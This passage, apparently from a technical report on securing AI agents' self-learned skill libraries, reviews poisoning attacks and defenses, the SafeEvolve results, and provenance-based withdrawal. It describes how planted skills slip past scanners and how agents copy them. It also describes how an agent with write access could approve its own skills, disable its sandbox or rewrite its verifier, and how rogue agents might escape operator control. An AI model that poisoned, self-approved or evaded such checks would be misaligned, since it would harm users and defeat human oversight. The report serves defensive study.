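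*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should need a person's approval to change a skill during a session that has loaded it. A log would record the person's decision and the hashes before and after the change, and the new version would need verification before the next session. The log would also record refused requests, which could show a reviewer that an agent keeps trying to alter the same skill.

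### Checking every route into the library

A check works only if every new skill has to pass through it. Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes and OpenClaw in June 2026, with GPT-5 as the model. Hermes had a security scanner for skills that users installed, but skills from its background review bypassed the scanner. All 40 attacks ended up as saved skills through that route. Where the scanner did run, it blocked one of the 40.

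OpenClaw queued all 40 skills for the user's approval, whichever way they arrived, so none entered the library automatically and the user had a chance to refuse them. The test doesn't show how many a real user would have approved.

Checking skills before they enter a library can also make the library more useful. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites an experiment with CoEvoSkills, a system that tests the skills it generates. Without its verifier, the system passed 41.1% of benchmark tasks, down from 71.1%. That verifier tested whether skills worked, though, and a working skill can still be unsafe.

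### What a check on submissions can't do

Wu and colleagues proved a limit on defenses that have access only to outside submissions and the names of the skills an agent calls. Once such a defense has let in a bad skill and an agent has read it, the agent is as likely to copy the skill as it would be with no defense.

The proof compares two runs of the same task, one with the defense and one without. The agent has the same planted skill in view in both, and the model, its instructions and every random choice are also the same. The defense can't see what the agent writes and changes nothing that affects the writing, so both runs produce the same new skill. It follows that:

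*infection rate ≥ chance that a planted skill gets in and is read × chance that the agent copies it after reading*

A submission check can reduce only how often the agent retrieves planted skills. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a filter that halved retrieval would lower the infection rate from 41.8% to 20.9%, but the agent would still copy just over half of the planted skills it read.

The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, but it shows that a better defense has to examine the agent's new skill or influence how the agent writes it. It doesn't show that examining the new skill will work. It also doesn't rule out a submission check that catches everything, though the ones Wu and colleagues tried fell well short. The code scanner Bandit flagged all eight planted skills, but only two after a small rewrite of the skills. A detector for malicious instructions also flagged all eight, along with 47%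 of the harmless library.

### Instructions against copying

Wu and colleagues' own defense influences what the agent writes by instructing it not to copy unnecessary parts of retrieved code. The agent's operator adds this instruction to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Across six models and two sets of tasks, it lowered infection rates to at most 1.8%, and no copied code contacted the test server. The highest infection rate in any other test was 6.7%, or one infection in 15 tasks.

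The defense also held up when the researchers disguised the planted code in several ways, but they did not test an attacker who knew the exact wording and optimized against it.

The measured drawbacks were small. Agents reused harmless code less often, and the largest drop was from 13.7% to 2.0% of tasks, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No model became significantly less likely to finish its task, but "finishing" meant submitting a solution within 15 steps, whether or not it was correct.

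This defense is poorly suited to honest mistakes. Ana's original script lacks a check, and an instruction to copy less can't add it. The instruction might even lead an agent adapting the repaired script to drop the check, since ordinary archives extract correctly without it. The experiments did not measure this.

### SafeEvolve

SafeEvolve, the defense that Mao and colleagues built, wraps around an existing learning method and works as follows:

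1. The learning method proposes a skill. A language model acting as a critic reads it, along with its history, and returns a risk score from 0 to 1 and the passages it considers unsafe.
2. A second prompt, the deleter, cuts those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything. The critic then scores the result.
3. The edited skill replaces the original if it still loads and has a lower risk score. After two failed attempts, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
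4. When a task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk.
5. If a task ends in harm, every skill retrieved for it gets a mark. Two marks, or a risk score of at least 0.6, retire a skill. The system also retires skills that prove unhelpful and keeps at most 32 active.

In the Git hook that uploaded a user's environment file, the deleter could remove the upload and keep the rest. But SafeEvolve would probably leave Ana's script unchanged, because the critic is instructed not to penalize a skill merely for lacking protective steps, and the deleter couldn't add the missing check. The script would stay in use until it had caused harm twice and both incidents had been detected.

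Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The table combines results from the 150 harmless tasks that followed in new sessions, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages. "Usefulness only" is a control that ranks and retires skills without any safety information. SecureClaw is a separate tool that audits OpenClaw and tightens its settings by fixed rules.

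| Defense | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness only | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| SecureClaw | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
| SafeEvolve | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |
| SafeEvolve without retirement for harm or risk | 8 (5.3%) | 91 (60.7%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm, and the share of new-session tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%. During learning, agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before (58.0%, compared with 58.4%), but in the new sessions they completed 19 fewer.

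Much of that loss seems to come from retiring skills. Without safety retirement, agents completed 30 more tasks than with the full system and caused harm in only two more. Retirement did stop agents from retrieving any of the 169 skills that had reached two marks, but many of those skills were evidently useful as well as risky.

SafeEvolve-UP, a variant designed to preserve usefulness, removes skills less readily. Its deleter must keep the harmless steps and original structure. An edited skill can replace the original only if it passes a small set of harmless tasks without losing too much usefulness. If it fails, the original may go into a reversible quarantine. Skills that cause trouble later first drop in the rankings, then enter quarantine, and are retired only after that. These changes recovered most of the lost usefulness but resulted in two more harmful tasks.

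The comparison supports checking skills more than it supports SafeEvolve's particular design. SecureClaw allowed one more harmful task than SafeEvolve, a difference that could easily be chance, and agents using SecureClaw completed 29 more tasks. The control without safety information prevented 20 harmful outcomes overall, but it eliminated all 21 with EvoSkill while harmful tasks with AutoSkill rose from 11 to 12. SafeEvolve reduced the AutoSkill number to 5. So a library owner can't assume that discarding unhelpful skills will also remove the dangerous ones.

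### Finding a bad skill's descendants

Retiring a harmful skill leaves its copies in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a skill's current name and author don't establish whether it can be trusted, since copying can hide an untrusted source while preserving its influence. A curator therefore has to find and remove everything that came from the harmful skill or depends on it.

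Suppose the curator had admitted the original, flawed `extract-archive`, and Ana's library now holds five skills. The runtime has recorded which skills the agent had in view when it wrote each one, and which skills call which others.

| Skill | Link to the flaw | Found with the records? | Found without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `extract-archive` | Contains the original flaw | Yes | Yes, it caused the alarm |
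| `import-delivery` | Calls `extract-archive` | Yes | Yes, its code names the skill it calls |
| `restore-project` | Contains a renamed copy of the flawed code | Yes | Only if a search recognizes the copied code |
| `test-backups` | Calls `restore-project` | Yes | Only after someone finds `restore-project` |
| `draw-chart` | None, although the agent had `extract-archive` in view | Yes, a false alarm | No |

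Without the records, a curator who follows the calls finds only two of the four affected skills. The other two remain available, and a malicious backup could still write outside the project folder. With the records, the curator finds all four and has to read `draw-chart` to clear it.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes withdrawing the whole group before repairing anything, so that no agent uses or copies a descendant in the meantime. The curator would withdraw all five skills and return `draw-chart` after a quick look. The curator would then add the missing check to `extract-archive` and `restore-project` and return them. Only then could `import-delivery` and `test-backups` return, after tests with the repaired skills they call.

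Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested this approach on stored tool procedures and agent memories whose sources had been deleted, corrected or replaced. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available. The new method left none, because it is designed to withdraw every item recorded as derived from an affected source, and the test assumed those records were complete. The method produced working replacements for 5.1% to 45.1% of the items it considered potentially repairable, depending on the test, so most stayed out of use.

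A commercial system, Zep Agent Skills, works similarly. According to *Learning by Doing* (2026), deleting a task's record immediately makes every skill that cites that record unavailable, and the system then schedules repairs.

If the same model writes another extractor from scratch and omits the same check, records of descent won't link the two. The curator should therefore also scan the whole library with a static analyzer that has a rule for this flaw.

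Deleting a skill from the library may not remove every copy. *OBLIVION* (2026) describes how a deleted skill can survive in an agent's memory, archives, old transcripts or cached fragments of code, from which an agent could rebuild it. Its removal process searches several such places and keeps a receipt for each deletion. Harm outside the library needs separate repair. For example, deleting the skill behind the Git hook won't remove hooks that agents have already installed, which will keep uploading files.

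### Who controls the checks

All these checks require someone other than the agent to control the store that holds the skills and their records, the keys used to approve them, and the environment in which they run. If the agent can write directly to the store, it can add a skill that nobody reviewed or erase the record of where a skill came from. If it has the keys, it can approve its own work. If it controls the environment, it can turn off the sandbox or change the verifying program to accept everything.

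Lin and colleagues warn that an agent that can modify all of its own components can also modify its defenses, so a security check has nothing fixed to rely on. The system-prompt defense and SafeEvolve have the same weakness, because such an agent could rewrite the prompt or reset its skills' risk scores.

Ana doesn't need to approve every use of a skill to meet this condition. She could keep the library on a server where her agent can read approved skills and submit new ones but can't change the library or the checking software. A separate program could handle routine decisions under rules that she or a curator sets.

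### When rogue agents hold their own library

If agents escape their operators' control, keep themselves running on computers they have obtained, and maintain their own skill library, no outsider can install an admission gate, withdraw a skill or rely on the library's records. Any account of what outsiders could still do rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

If investigators capture a copy of the library, they can examine it as they would any untrusted code. Static analysis might show which weaknesses the skills exploit and which accounts or servers they use, so the owners of those systems can fix the weaknesses and cut off access. Sandbox tests could reveal more. But the copy shows the library only at the moment of capture, some skills may depend on services that investigators can't reproduce, and the agents could have falsified the records of descent.

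Investigators would also need to protect the agents that help them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reading a malicious skill was enough for an agent to reproduce it. An agent that examines captured skills should therefore be unable to save skills, and it shouldn't pass code in its notes to agents that can.

The owners of other libraries can refuse the rogue agents' skills. A library that accepts only skills signed by its own curator would refuse them by default, even if no one had captured a copy. Blocking captured skills by their hashes would help less, because any small edit to a skill changes its hash.

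Refusing the skills elsewhere would limit their spread, but the rogue agents could keep using and improving them. They could also rewrite a skill and submit it through an ordinary account. The curator might have no way to know where it came from and would have to judge it like any other stranger's code.
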